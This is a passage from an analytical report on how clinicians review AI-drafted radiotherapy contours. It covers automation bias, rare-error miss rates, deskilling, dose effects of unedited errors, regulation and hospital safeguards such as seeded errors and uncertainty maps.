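Errors were common in most of these experiments. Half of the plans in the checklist study contained an error, and the AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 mammograms. AuntMinnieEurope notes that the AI in the manipulation study was wrong 30% of the time, far more often than a system in clinical use. Serious errors are rarer in real drafts, so reviewers are probably more likely to miss them.

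People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005) with volunteers doing an artificial baggage-screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. People who seldom find a target tend to stop searching sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report one.

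Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. Wolfe, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), supposed that about 0.4% of cases in ordinary North American screening have cancer.

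The evidence from experts is mixed. Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the share of abnormal chest images from 2% to 28% and found no significant change in how well observers separated normal from abnormal. This result may be compatible with the other findings, because rarity could mainly make readers more reluctant to report an abnormality. They would then miss more abnormalities and raise fewer false alarms, while their ability to tell normal from abnormal stayed the same.

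Contour review also differs from a search for cancer in that making small corrections gives reviewers a reason to keep looking, even if large errors are rare. As drafts improve, though, the small corrections disappear too, as they did at Imperial College. To test whether small corrections keep reviewers looking, an experiment could place the same serious error in a set of otherwise rough drafts and in a set of otherwise excellent ones.

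### Losing the skill to work unaided

Reviewers need to know where the edge of an organ should be to notice that a draft has misplaced it. Clinicians have traditionally learned this by drawing contours themselves. Buchner and colleagues warn that staff who no longer draw by hand may lose that skill, and that it matters most in complex cases, where software is most likely to fail. Nicholson and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that some of the Dublin users may have done badly because they had never worked without the software.

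The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI can highlight possible polyps on live video. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. The share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% of those done without AI in the three months after.

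Critics replied that the study compared different patients at different times, so it could not show that the AI had caused the fall. The total number of colonoscopies also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the endoscopists may have been busier or more tired. Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for experts to lose the ability to recognize polyps. They may instead have grown used to prompts and searched less actively without them, as the mammogram readers seem to have done.

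Contouring skills could be more vulnerable than endoscopy skills in one respect, because an endoscopist who uses AI still does the whole examination, while a clinician who edits a good draft may draw very little. A hospital could check for a loss of skill by asking staff to contour the same scans by hand before it introduces the software and again a year or two later.

### Fewer failures, and fewer caught

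Better drafts and worse checking push the number of missed errors in opposite directions, so the outcome depends on which changes more. For each type of error,

missed failures = failures × miss rate.

At the Beijing rates of 3.30% and 0.64%, 330 of every 10,000 contours failed before the update and 64 failed after it. Reviewers would therefore let more failures through after the update only if the share they missed grew more than about fivefold, for instance from 10% to over 52%.

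If reviewers already missed 20% of failures, the number missed could not rise at all, even if they stopped checking.

| | Original software | Newer, same checking | Newer, miss rate doubles | Newer, no checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 10,000 contours | 330 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 40% | 100% |
| Failures the reviewer corrects | 264 | 51 | 38 | 0 |
| Failures that get through | 66 | 13 | 26 | 64 |

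A doubled miss rate is a fairly pessimistic guess, because in the baggage experiment the miss rate slightly less than doubled when the number of targets fell tenfold. Even if the miss rate did double, fewer than half as many failures would get through as before. Patients would be safer, although the reviewer would correct 38 failures instead of 264.

She would also have to work much longer for each failure she corrected. In the Beijing experiment, oncologists spent about 19 minutes per patient reviewing and editing drafts from the original software and 15 minutes on those from the newer version. With six contours per patient, that is about 2 hours of work per corrected failure before the update and 11 hours after it. Some of that time goes on smaller improvements, but a busy department might understandably want to cut it.

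Some structures improved less than the average. For the clinical target volume, the failure rate fell from 1.67% to 0.67%, so a rise in the miss rate from 20% to 50% would cancel the improvement. For the femur, the failure rate only halved. The calculation also treats every failure as equally harmful, but one missed group of lymph nodes could do more harm than several badly drawn femurs.

There is a deeper problem with the failure rates themselves. Wang and colleagues counted failures by comparing drafts with the approved contours, so an error that nobody corrected did not count. The 330 and the 64 are therefore closer to the number of failures that oncologists caught than to the number that occurred. If they caught all the failures in the count and none outside it,

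missed failures = caught failures × miss rate ÷ (1 − miss rate).

If reviewers missed 20% of failures, about 82 got through in addition to the 330 they caught. The same number would get through with the newer software if the miss rate rose to 56%, a possibility the simpler calculation had ruled out.

| Miss rate with the original software | Miss rate at which as many get through, if the count includes every failure | The same, if the count includes only caught failures |
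|---|---|---|
| 10% | 52% | 36% |
| 20% | Impossible | 56% |
| 40% | Impossible | 77% |

In principle, the apparent improvement could come entirely from reviewers missing more failures. If the software had failed on 4% of contours throughout, a rise in the miss rate from about 18% to 84% would have produced the same fall in the number of failures caught. That is very unlikely in Beijing, because the senior oncologists' blind ratings also favoured the newer drafts. But those ratings covered only 21 patients, with six contours each. At a failure rate of 0.64%, that sample would contain fewer than one failure on average, so the ratings show that the typical draft improved but provide little evidence about rare failures. To observe even ten failures, the hospital would need reference contours for about 260 patients, from people who had never seen the drafts.

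## When light editing is sound judgment

A missed contouring error harms the patient only if it changes the dose, and many errors barely change it. An oncologist who spends ten minutes tidying the contour on the far side of a kidney has ten minutes less for the edge of the tumour. In adaptive treatment, the patient's bladder also keeps filling while staff edit. A reviewer who makes few edits may therefore be using her expertise well.

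### Where a few millimetres matter

The dose gradient is how quickly the dose changes from one point to the next. Over a short distance,

change in dose ≈ dose gradient × size of the error.

Suppose the dose falls by 3 Gy per millimetre just outside the target but by only 0.2 Gy per millimetre 5 cm away. If a draft contour stops 3 mm short of an organ's true edge on the side facing the target, the organ's highest dose will be about 9 Gy more than the plan shows for an organ just outside the target, and 0.6 Gy more for one 5 cm away.

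Some organs have a limit on their average dose instead. For these, an error matters if the misdrawn part receives a very different dose from the rest. For example, a draft might leave out 3 cm³ of a 30 cm³ parotid gland that receives an average of 28 Gy. If the missing part also receives 28 Gy, the average doesn't change. If it receives 55 Gy, the average for the rest is (30 × 28 − 3 × 55) ÷ 27, or 25 Gy. The plan then appears to meet a 26 Gy limit that the gland actually exceeds.

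*Clinical acceptance and dosimetric impact of automatically delineated elective target* (Koteva, Eiben and colleagues, 2024) tested how often such errors matter in head and neck cancer. For 13 patients, the researchers made treatment plans from unedited drafts and compared the doses with those from plans based on an oncologist's contours. A second oncologist rated how much each contour needed to change, without knowing which ones were drafts.

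When this oncologist wanted only minor changes, the doses typically differed by less than 5% of the prescription, about the same as for drafts that needed no changes. The differences could be significant if the contour lay on a steep dose gradient. In one case, the oncologist thought a brainstem draft needed only minimal adjustment, but the error had a large effect on the dose.

Other edits may only replace one acceptable opinion with another. In *Evaluating the dosimetric impact of deep‐learning‐based auto‐segmentation in prostate cancer radiotherapy*, the AI drafts of the bladder and femoral heads matched each of two sets of manual contours more closely than those sets matched each other.

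### Fewer edits without obvious harm

The best evidence from routine practice comes from the University of California, Los Angeles, where Abdulkadir, Luximon and colleagues (2023, *Human factors in the clinical implementation of deep learning-based automated contouring*) followed the first 30 patients after their department introduced software for MRI-guided pelvic treatment. They also asked three expert planners to contour 20 cases from scratch. Ten cases were from before the software arrived and ten from after, and the planners did not know which were which.

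| Organ | Slices left unmodified | Dice score against experts, before | Dice score against experts, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right femoral head | 96% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Left femoral head | 95% | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Bladder | 60% | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Rectum | 68% | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Agreement with the experts improved slightly for three organs and fell for the rectum, though the fall was not statistically significant. Contours of the femoral heads also became more consistent.

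The drafts clearly influenced the planners. In an earlier test on 20 past cases, the median Dice score for the software's rectum contours was 0.87. When planners started from the drafts, the median score between draft and final contour was 0.98. Abdulkadir and colleagues concluded that there was automation bias, but that it had "little deleterious effect" on treatment planning. An experienced planner reviewed the final contours and found four slices, in two patients, with a low chance of affecting the dose enough to require action, and none with a moderate or high chance.

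The dose results are also reassuring, though less so than the averages suggest. After the software was introduced, the highest dose to the rectum differed by only 0.9 Gy on average between the experts' contours and those used in treatment. But the standard deviation was 2.5 Gy, so the difference in some patients was probably several gray. For the bladder, the standard deviation fell from 4.1 Gy to 0.6 Gy. That favours the software, but a single outlier among the ten earlier patients could have produced the larger figure.

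Thirty patients are too few to rule out occasional harm. Even if none of them had a serious deviation, the true rate could be as high as about 10%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. The grading also depended on one reviewer's opinion. An interim report by the same group, *Measuring the Clinical Impact of the Introduction of a Novel Auto-Contouring Workflow* (2021), listed six low-significance slices among the first ten patients. The later paper lists only four among the first 30 patients, who should include those ten, so the reviewer may have regraded some slices. The interim report also concluded that there was little automation bias.

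### Planning on drafts that nobody edited

In *Essentially unedited deep‐learning‐based OARs are suitable for rigorous oropharyngeal and laryngeal cancer*, Koo, Caudell and colleagues (2023) went further and tested software drafts without a reviewer's edits. They studied 40 throat cancer patients at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida. For each patient, they kept the physician's targets, replaced 13 organ contours with the drafts and made a new plan. Then they measured the dose this plan would give to the organs as the physician had drawn them. This counted the dose to any tissue the drafts had left out, which the replanning test at Birjand appears not to have done.

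Coverage of the main target was almost the same as in the original plans. Of 896 checks against dose goals, only five (0.6%) passed on the drafts but failed on the physician's contours.

That percentage makes the drafts look too good, because many of the goals were so easy to meet that no plausible contouring error could have changed the result. The brainstem received an average of about 4 Gy against a limit of 36 Gy. A stricter comparison uses only the organ goals that the new plans missed on the physician's contours. There were about 120 of these, as planners often accept such misses to give the tumour its full dose. Five of them, or about 4%, did not show up on the draft contours, which is still a low share.

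Two of the five show that the location of an error can matter more than its size. One draft of the larynx left out two slices at the top, where the dose was high, and included two extra slices at the bottom, where it was low. The errors partly cancelled out in volume, but both made the dose look lower. On the draft contour, 30.3% of the larynx received at least 55 Gy, which met the goal of less than 32%, but on the physician's contour the figure was 34.5%.

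In the other case, the draft of the oral cavity enclosed 249 cm³ and the physician's contour 181 cm³, partly because the draft included too much of the lip. The extra tissue received less radiation, which lowered the draft's average dose to 31.7 Gy, just under the limit of 32 Gy. The average dose for the physician's contour was 34.1 Gy.

The study used one program at one hospital, and a single physician drew all the reference contours. No physician formally assessed the new plans. Varian, which makes radiotherapy equipment, helped fund the work. Koo and colleagues still suggest that physicians check the organ drafts when they draw the targets, with particular attention to the larynx, the oral cavity and perhaps the salivary glands under the jaw.

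Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Auto-Segmentation and Auto-Planning in Automated Radiotherapy for Prostate Cancer*, found no statistically significant dose differences between plans made with edited and unedited organ contours in 20 patients. But they used planning software that predicts the dose from past plans, and they warn that it may produce much the same plan whichever contours it receives. In such a small sample, even a sizeable difference may also not be statistically significant. For example, the share of the penile bulb receiving at least 50 Gy was 46% with edited contours and 56% with unedited ones. Huang and colleagues suggest editing the contours of organs far from the target less, but still checking them.

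### What patient outcomes have shown so far

Even a good dose comparison cannot show whether patients do equally well. Cleveland Clinic's *Clinical Outcomes for AI vs. Physician-Drawn Contours After Prostate Brachytherapy Comparable* (2025) does not compare patients treated using AI contours with patients treated using physicians' contours, though its headline might give that impression.

In *Clinical Correlation of Physician and Auto-Generated Contours on Post-Implant CT*, Bommireddy, Reddy and colleagues compared physician and auto-generated contours and asked whether the dose calculated from each predicted which patients' cancers would return. They analysed 83 patients who had received implants of radioactive seeds in the prostate in 2009, with a prescribed dose of 144 Gy and a median follow-up of 16 years. The contours were made on scans taken after the implant, so they could not have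 affected where the seeds went.

| Contours | Median prostate volume | Median dose received by at least 90% of the prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Physician | 28 cm³ | 143 Gy |
| First program (MIM) | 35 cm³ | 141 Gy |
| Second program (ART-Plan) | 65 cm³ | 111 Gy |

The second program's contours were probably far too large, since the median volume on ultrasound at the time of the implant was 33 cm³. But none of the three sets of doses predicted a later rise in prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker of recurrence. The second program's doses were significantly associated with clinical recurrence before adjustment for other factors (p = 0.04), but not after (p = 0.08).

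The study could easily have missed a real relationship between dose and recurrence, because about 90% of patients were free of clinical recurrence after ten years and only about eight had one. Doses from the physicians' contours didn't predict recurrence either, so the same result for the software is little evidence of whether its contours were as good. Cleveland Clinic says it is too early to rely on automatic contours without a physician's check, and its researchers plan to expand the study to 300 patients.

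### Approving a colleague's draft

Physicians were approving contours drawn by other people long before software drew them. At the Mayo Clinic, dosimetry staff usually draft the contours of organs at risk and an oncologist revises them. In *Validation of clinical acceptability of deep-learning-based automated segmentation of organs-at-risk*, Lucido, DeWees and colleagues (2023) compared this arrangement with one in which software drafts the contours.

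Eight oncologists revised draft contours for 19 head and neck patients. For each patient, one oncologist revised a dosimetry assistant's draft and another revised the software's, and neither knew the source of the draft they were given. Two experts had drawn the reference contours with their team, spending an average of 11.6 hours per patient.

| | Software draft, unrevised | Software draft, revised | Human draft, revised |
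|---|---|---|---|
| Mean Dice score against reference | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| 95th-percentile surface error | 2.2 mm | 2.8 mm | 5.3 mm |
| Average error in an organ's mean dose | 0.4 Gy | 0.4 Gy | 0.8 Gy |
| Oncologist's revision time | None | 0.7 hours | 1.1 hours |

The oncologists' revisions moved the software's contours slightly further from the reference. No revision raised a contour's Dice score by more than about 0.05, while 22 of the 777 contours (3%) lost more than 0.1. The four worst drafts had Dice scores below 0.5 and stayed below 0.5 after revision. Lighter editing would therefore have saved time without lowering average accuracy, but the few bad drafts needed much better editing than they got.

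The comparison favours the software in one respect, because the software was trained on contours by the same two experts who produced the reference. Its drafts already followed their habits, so an oncologist with a different but acceptable style would score lower for editing the drafts to match that style.

The human drafts give a more realistic picture of what review achieved before AI. Mayo's assistants normally leave the carotid arteries and the brachial plexus for the oncologist to draw. In this experiment, the oncologists added the brachial plexus for only 13 of the 19 patients and the carotid arteries for none. The software had drawn both structures for all 19. The blinded files had no empty entries as reminders, so the oncologists might do better in the clinic. Still, their contours depended heavily on what the draft contained, even when a person had made it.

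Replacing a human draft with a better software draft can therefore improve care even if the reviewer is just as likely to miss errors. But reviewers may treat the two kinds of draft differently. Lucido and colleagues did not score the assistants' drafts before revision, so we can't tell from their results whether the oncologists corrected a larger share of human errors than of software errors.

One program can repeat the same mistake in every patient at the hospital, whereas eight assistants will make somewhat different mistakes.

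### Where the case is weaker

A mistake that is harmless in almost every patient can still harm a few. Suppose a program always draws a certain organ 4 mm too short, and the dose is steep at that spot in 2% of patients. A test on 30 patients has a 55% chance of including none of these cases, but a hospital that contours the organ in 500 patients a year will see about ten. *Dosimetric impact of contour editing on CT and MRI deep‐learning autosegmentation* acknowledges that, for brain organs, a small sample may not include a patient whose small organ lies very close to a steep gradient. Reviewers will have to notice these exceptions after learning from hundreds of other patients that the error doesn't matter.

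Most of the reassuring evidence also concerns organs at risk, which are easier to draw than targets. In *Clinical feasibility of Ethos auto-segmentation for adaptive whole-breast cancer treatment*, two oncologists judged that 98.6% of the AI's organ contours needed minor changes at most, compared with 86.7% of clinical target volumes. For the boost, a smaller region that receives extra dose, 22.2% of contours were unusable or needed major corrections. The target contours were copied from earlier ones onto the new scan, so the target figures do not measure how well AI draws targets.

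Newer software can outline targets from prompts, such as a written description of the patient's cancer. *From Vision to Context* (2026) reviews 13 studies of such tools, none of which measured the effect on dose. Older evidence on human contours gives little reason to assume that differences are harmless. *Challenges for Quality Assurance of Target Volume Delineation in Clinical Trials* reports that variation in organ contours led to significant differences in dose in eight of 12 studies. But those studies compared contours drawn by different people, which may differ more than a draft and its edited version.

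Narrow margins make light editing riskier. Stereotactic treatment delivers a few large doses, with a steep fall in dose around the target. If a contouring error halves the dose to some tissue in one session, that tissue loses 10% of its total dose over a five-session course, but less than 2% over thirty sessions. Adaptive treatment is meant to allow narrower margins too, but at Essen a 3 mm margin left some missed tissue underdosed even after editing. A reviewer who has learned which errors are safe to leave with a 10 mm margin will have to relearn this if her hospital reduces the margin to 3 mm.

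### Harmless errors and deliberate choices

The plans in Koo's study met nearly all the same goals on the draft contours as on the physician contours, although nobody had decided which errors to leave. So harmless results alone cannot show that a reviewer used good judgment.

Suppose AI drafts contain 100 errors, 95 of them harmless. A reviewer who approves everything without looking will leave all 100, and an auditor who examines ten of them at random has a 58% chance of finding only harmless ones. A careful reviewer might correct the five dangerous errors and leave most of the rest. Both reviewers would make few or no edits, and an auditor could easily fail to tell them apart.

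Deciding that an error is harmless is also difficult, because reviewers usually edit contours before the treatment plan is made and have to predict where the dose will change steeply. Willmann, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the impact of target volume contouring variations*, tested how well clinicians can make such predictions. Four radiation oncologists and three medical physicists judged whether each of 54 altered target contours would make the dose to nearby organs better, worse or no different. The contours came from 14 patients with glioblastoma, a brain cancer, and the researchers compared the clinicians' answers with actual plans.

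The clinicians expected harm from 46% of the changes that made no difference. No clinician predicted an improvement, although four changes produced one. Agreement between pairs of evaluators was weak to moderate (kappa 0.33 to 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect).

These results partly support lighter editing, because clinicians who overestimate harm will make many unnecessary corrections. But the results also make it harder to assume that an unedited line reflects a reliable judgment about dose. The test covered only doses to healthy organs, so clinicians may be better or worse at judging whether a target will receive enough radiation.

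Software may help with these predictions. *Comparing the Performance of Radiation Oncologists versus a Deep Learning Dose Predictor* (Kamath, Mercado Auf der Maur and colleagues, 2024) used 54 altered contours to compare three oncologists with a model that predicts dose directly from contours. The model was better at identifying changes that would worsen the dose. A reviewer who had such predictions could concentrate on the places where an edit would matter.

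Some light editing clearly does not reflect a settled judgment. The therapist in Cyprus began editing far more after Doolan and colleagues presented their findings, and so had presumably not judged all the earlier omissions harmless. At Birjand, too, the errors left in the prostate target were often too large to explain as deliberate.

Hospitals could look for signs of deliberate judgment in their existing records by comparing each edit with the dose map of the approved plan. Reviewers who leave harmless errors alone on purpose should make more of their edits where the dose changes sharply. But drafts may also be worse near a tumour, which would produce the same pattern even if reviewers ignored dose. Placing identical errors in drafts, both near the tumour and far from it, would rule out that explanation.

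## Ways to keep the review independent

Official rules mostly rely on telling reviewers to be careful. A hospital can also organise the review so that the draft influences them less, but this takes more staff time, and much of the evidence for it is indirect.

### What the rules require

In September 2023, NICE approved contouring software from nine companies for the NHS, on condition that a healthcare professional reviews the contours before clinical use. In its 2024 guidance, the Royal College of Radiologists says that whoever approves a contour is responsible for its use. The approver is usually a clinical oncologist, but a department can delegate approval to a radiographer or dosimetrist.

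The College also recommends that the reviewer check each structure on every slice and in all three viewing planes, giving priority to the target and the organs close to it. Departments should set aside time for this in job plans, with more time where the software tends to do badly. They should also keep a fully manual route available in case the software fails.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can override or stop them, and can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias. The article does not apply yet. A law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those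 used in employment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The second group includes medical devices, and therefore contouring software. The original date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing.

Article 14 may never apply directly to contouring software. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed exempting AI medical devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, though it could add rules later, according to the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine*. ICTRecht's *MDR moves to Section B of the AI Act* explains that the Commission could still write the substance of Article 14 into a specification for devices.

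The European Parliament's health committee voted on 3 December 2026 to largely keep the Commission's proposed reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The German testing association TÜV-Verband warned on the same day that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients, although its members earn money from testing devices. The full Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text.

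None of these rules requires a hospital to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch. A hospital meets NICE's condition once a professional has reviewed the contours, however many errors remain. Article 14 concerns awareness of automation bias, but a reviewer who understands that bias well can still leave a wrong contour uncorrected.

The College comes closest, since it wants departments to monitor for automation bias and lists deliberately introducing errors as one way to test for it. But the regular test it recommends runs the software on stored scans, which doesn't involve the reviewer. It also suggests that reviewers rename the contours they have checked or document the review with a checklist. A reviewer in a hurry could do either without looking at most of the slices.

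### Seven safeguards

Hospitals have several ways to go further. They differ mainly in whether they weaken the draft's influence, measure it, or only check the software.

| Safeguard | What it changes | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contouring before seeing the draft | The clinician commits to a line before the draft can influence it | Most of the time the software saves | Indirect: at Birjand, unaided errors on the prostate were almost independent |
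| Second clinician who has not seen the draft | The department gets an opinion the draft has not influenced | Another contour drawn by hand | Indirect, from the same result |
| Checklist | The reviewer looks at known weak spots | A few minutes per patient | Fairly good for finished plans, thinner for contours |
| Seeded errors | The department learns what reviewers miss | Preparation and extra reviews | Good as a measurement, uncertain as a way to improve reviewing |
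| Feedback on editing patterns | Reviewers see how their habits differ from their colleagues' | Little, once records exist | One therapist in Cyprus edited far more, with unknown effect on accuracy |
| Yearly test on fixed cases | The department notices when the software changes | Little, if automated | Sound for software, but does not test reviewers |
| Continued manual practice | Clinicians keep the skill they need to spot errors | Time for contouring by hand | Indirect, from colonoscopy |

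### Contouring before seeing the draft

A hospital could hide the AI draft until the clinician has finished her own contour, so that the draft can't influence it. The software could then mark every place where the two contours differ by more than, say, 5 mm, and she would settle those places one by one. The draft could still sway her at that stage, but she would at least know that she had first drawn the line somewhere else.

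Doing this for every patient would give up most of the time the software saves. In adaptive treatment, the delay could also make the contours less accurate because the bladder keeps filling.

A quicker version is to draw only a few slices before seeing the draft, such as those where the target touches an organ with a strict dose limit. Another is to hide the draft for every tenth patient. This doesn't make the other nine reviews more independent, but it gives the department unaided contours for measuring how strongly drafts influence its staff.

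Drawing first may also do harm, because clinicians can become attached to their own contours. For brain metastases, the draft was typically more accurate than the radiologists' unaided contours, so a radiologist who kept her own would often be rejecting a better one. Drawing first therefore makes most sense for structures that clinicians contour better than the software does, as the two oncologists at Birjand did with the prostate.

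The College notes that a user who contours by hand first might judge the draft differently, but it gives no figures. A trial could settle this fairly easily by randomly assigning clinicians to contour by hand first or edit the draft straight away. It would include some drafts with known errors and compare the errors that remain and the time taken.

### A second clinician who has not seen the draft

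The College encourages departments to peer-review all accepted contours and suggests independent contour review as an additional check. In an ordinary peer-review meeting, however, the reviewer sees a contour that a colleague has already made from the AI draft, so the draft can influence them both.

The earlier example of shared errors shows how much this matters. In it, clinicians who edit the draft leave 70% of its error and add random errors with a standard deviation of 2 mm, while those who work unaided make random errors with a standard deviation of 4 mm. Suppose the first reviewer edits the draft, and the department investigates whenever the two reviewers' contours differ by more than 5 mm.

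| Second clinician | Chance of an investigation if the draft is 10 mm off | Chance if the draft is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Edits the same draft | 8% | 8% |
| Contours unaided | 68% | 26% |

When both clinicians edit the draft, the department pays for a second review without learning whether the first one worked. A clinician who contours without the draft raises many more false alarms, but investigating only gaps of more than 8 mm between the two contours cuts the false alarm rate to 7%. At that threshold, the unaided contour still reveals 41% of the 10 mm errors.

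Few departments could have a second clinician draw the target for every patient. It would be easier to justify for stereotactic treatment, where small errors matter most. The second clinician could also draw only the part of the target beside the most sensitive organ.

### Checklists

A checklist can keep a reviewer from looking only where the draft has contours, though it can't make her opinion independent. If the contour of the spinal cord stops too early, there is no line on the slices beyond it to attract her attention. A checklist item for both ends of the cord prompts her to check those slices too.

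The College reports that checklists and standardised processes reduce the risk of automation bias, and suggests a separate checklist for each part of the body. Nealon and colleagues also found that physicists caught more errors in automatic plans with a checklist than without one. But the physicists were checking finished plans, and a checklist may help less with contouring errors that only someone who knows the anatomy can recognise.

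The best checklist items probably come from errors the department has found itself. The College advises departments to collect the errors they find when they first test the software, and to discuss badly drawn cases at peer review. The list needs updating whenever the software changes, or staff will keep searching for errors the new version no longer makes. It should also stay short, because reviewers who tick the same forty boxes for every patient may stop reading them.

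### Seeded errors

Planting known errors in drafts is the most direct way to learn what reviewers miss, because the department knows what was there to find. In past tests, a single check often missed a third to a half of the errors, but each department needs to measure the rate for its own software and staff.

The safest way to test reviewers with deliberate errors is to place the errors in copies of old cases and mix these with the day's work, so that a missed error can't reach a patient. The errors also have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who spots a crudely deleted block of slices may still miss a smooth, plausible line through the wrong tissue. The College suggests keeping a local set of badly drawn cases to train new users, and the same set could supply realistic test errors.

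A small test measures the miss rate only roughly. If reviewers miss 8 of 20 seeded errors, the estimate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 19% to 64%. If they miss 40 of 100, it runs from about 30% to 50%. Most departments would have to pool results over several months, and could say little about any one reviewer.

Seeding might also improve reviewing, because people miss more errors when errors are rare. At the failure rate of the newer software in Beijing, a reviewer with six contours per patient would see one failure in about 26 patients. If the department added one test case for every ten patients, she would see failures more than three times as often. This could keep her looking for errors, or she could learn to recognise the test cases. Reviewers who know about the test may also catch more errors than they usually would, which probably inflated the detection rates at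 the chart rounds.

### Feedback, yearly tests and manual practice

Departments that already use control charts can show each reviewer how much she edits compared with her colleagues, but she may then start editing just to change her position on the chart. The College already warns that reviewers tend to edit drafts unnecessarily to make them look more like human work, which takes time and barely affects the treatment. Showing reviewers the errors they missed in cases seeded with errors would be better, because they could improve their scores only by finding more errors.

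Departments should run the College's test at least once a year and after any change to the imaging system, using a local library of scans on which they have already assessed the software. The drafts can change after an upgrade to the scanner's image processing or a change of hardware or memory, even if nobody retrains the model. The College also advises hospitals to archive the original drafts, because moving files between systems can erase the record of which software version produced them.

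The same library could also test reviewers with one small addition, reference contours drawn by clinicians who never saw a draft. Reviewers could edit some of the library's drafts each year, and the department could calculate how much of each error remained. The department would have to rotate the cases, because a reviewer who remembered last year's answers could rely on memory instead of judgment.

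Manual practice protects the skill that all the other safeguards depend on. The College says that everyone who reviews drafts must keep up the ability to contour by hand, and that experienced clinicians may need to deliberately contour some cases this way, but it does not say how many. Evidence that AI erodes clinical skill is still indirect, but the extra work is easier to justify if the department also uses these contours in its unaided sample.

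### Showing where the software is uncertain

The College suggests showing reviewers how uncertain the software is, as one way to reduce automation bias. A reviewer with ten minutes could then spend most of them where the draft is likely to be wrong. Rogowski, Svalkvist and colleagues tested this idea at Skåne University Hospital in Lund, Sweden, in *Impact of deep learning model uncertainty on manual corrections to MRI-based auto-segmentation* (2025).

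The researchers used scans of 434 prostate cancer patients to train ten versions of a network, each on a different nine tenths of the data. For every voxel, each version produced a number between 0 and 1 for how strongly it classed the voxel as prostate. The researchers used the standard deviation of the ten numbers to measure uncertainty. If all ten versions produce 0.98, the uncertainty is 0. If five produce 0.1 and five produce 0.9, it is 0.42, close to the top of the scale. They did the same for the rectum and laid the results over the scan as a color map from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

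Four oncologists with 7 to 18 years of contouring experience edited drafts of the prostate target and rectum for 35 other patients. At least four weeks later they edited the same drafts again, this time with the map. The surface Dice scores below measure how closely the edited prostate target matches the draft at a 1 mm tolerance, so a higher score means less editing.

| Oncologist | Median time per patient, without map | Time saved with map | Median surface Dice against draft, without → with map |
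|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 minutes (own estimate) | None | 0.95 → 0.96 |
| C | 4.5 minutes | 15% | 0.93 → 0.96 |
| D | 7 minutes | 14% | 0.93 → 0.96 |
| E | 6 minutes | 33% | 0.91 → 0.99 |

Editing of the prostate changed most in the regions the map marked as certain, where the oncologists changed 50% fewer voxels than before. Rogowski and colleagues had instead expected the map to draw the oncologists' attention to the uncertain regions. Oncologist E, who saved the most time, typically moved only 1% of the prostate surface by more than 1 mm. Editing of the rectum showed no clear trend.

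The map sometimes prompted an edit. In one patient, an oncologist added a piece of rectum they had left out the first time, which lay in a highly uncertain region. Three of the four oncologists found the map helpful. Oncologist D did not, yet D's ratings of the drafts and of confidence in the final contours changed the most. One oncologist worried that less experienced colleagues might hesitate to edit outside the coloured areas.

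We don't know whether the contours became better or worse, because the researchers compared them with the draft and not with an independent reference. The oncologists also always used the map second, so they may have worked faster and edited less because they had already seen the cases. Repetition doesn't as easily explain why they made fewer edits to the prostate but not to the rectum, though with only four oncologists, chance or personal habit could explain much of the difference.

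### Why the map has to be right about its own errors

Less editing in the regions the map marks as certain is good if the draft is correct there, because the oncologists would have skipped changes that did not matter and saved time for those that did. If the draft is wrong there, the map makes the review worse.

Suppose a set of drafts contains 100 serious errors, and a reviewer without an uncertainty map catches 60. With the map, she catches 90% of the errors in regions marked as uncertain but only 30% in regions marked as certain. These figures are invented, but the drop from 60% to 30% in the certain regions mirrors the fall in editing at Lund.

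| Errors in regions marked as uncertain | Errors caught without map | Errors caught with map |
|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 60 | 84 |
| 50 of 100 | 60 | 60 |
| 30 of 100 | 60 | 48 |

With these numbers, the map helps only if it marks more than half of the serious errors. A map that marked 30% of them would leave patients worse off than no map, even though each marked error would be real and the reviewer would probably find the map useful.

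A map of this kind can be expected to miss some errors, because it measures how much ten networks disagree, and any two of them share eight ninths of their training scans. If the training contours contain a consistent mistake, all ten networks will probably learn it and agree, for the same reason that two reviewers who edit the same draft agree with each other. The software in Groningen, for example, had learned to end the spinal cord at a particular vertebra. Ten versions trained on the same contours would presumably all stop there, and the map would show no uncertainty about the missing part.

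Rogowski and colleagues warn that relying on the map could lead to overconfidence where the training data do not match local practice. At Lund the match was good because the hospital's own oncologists had drawn the training contours. A hospital that buys software trained elsewhere can't assume a good match.

A department can check the uncertainty map before showing it to anyone. It would take a set of patients with reference contours drawn by people who had not seen the drafts, find the places where the draft is more than, say, 5 mm off, and count how many of them the map marks as certain. If the map marks many of these large errors as certain, it should stay off, however much time it saves.

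### How many unaided contours a department needs

The residual share is the best single measure for checking each month whether drafts have started to influence a department's reviewers more. The example below shows how large a sample this check would need. Its inputs are assumptions, some taken from the Essen results.

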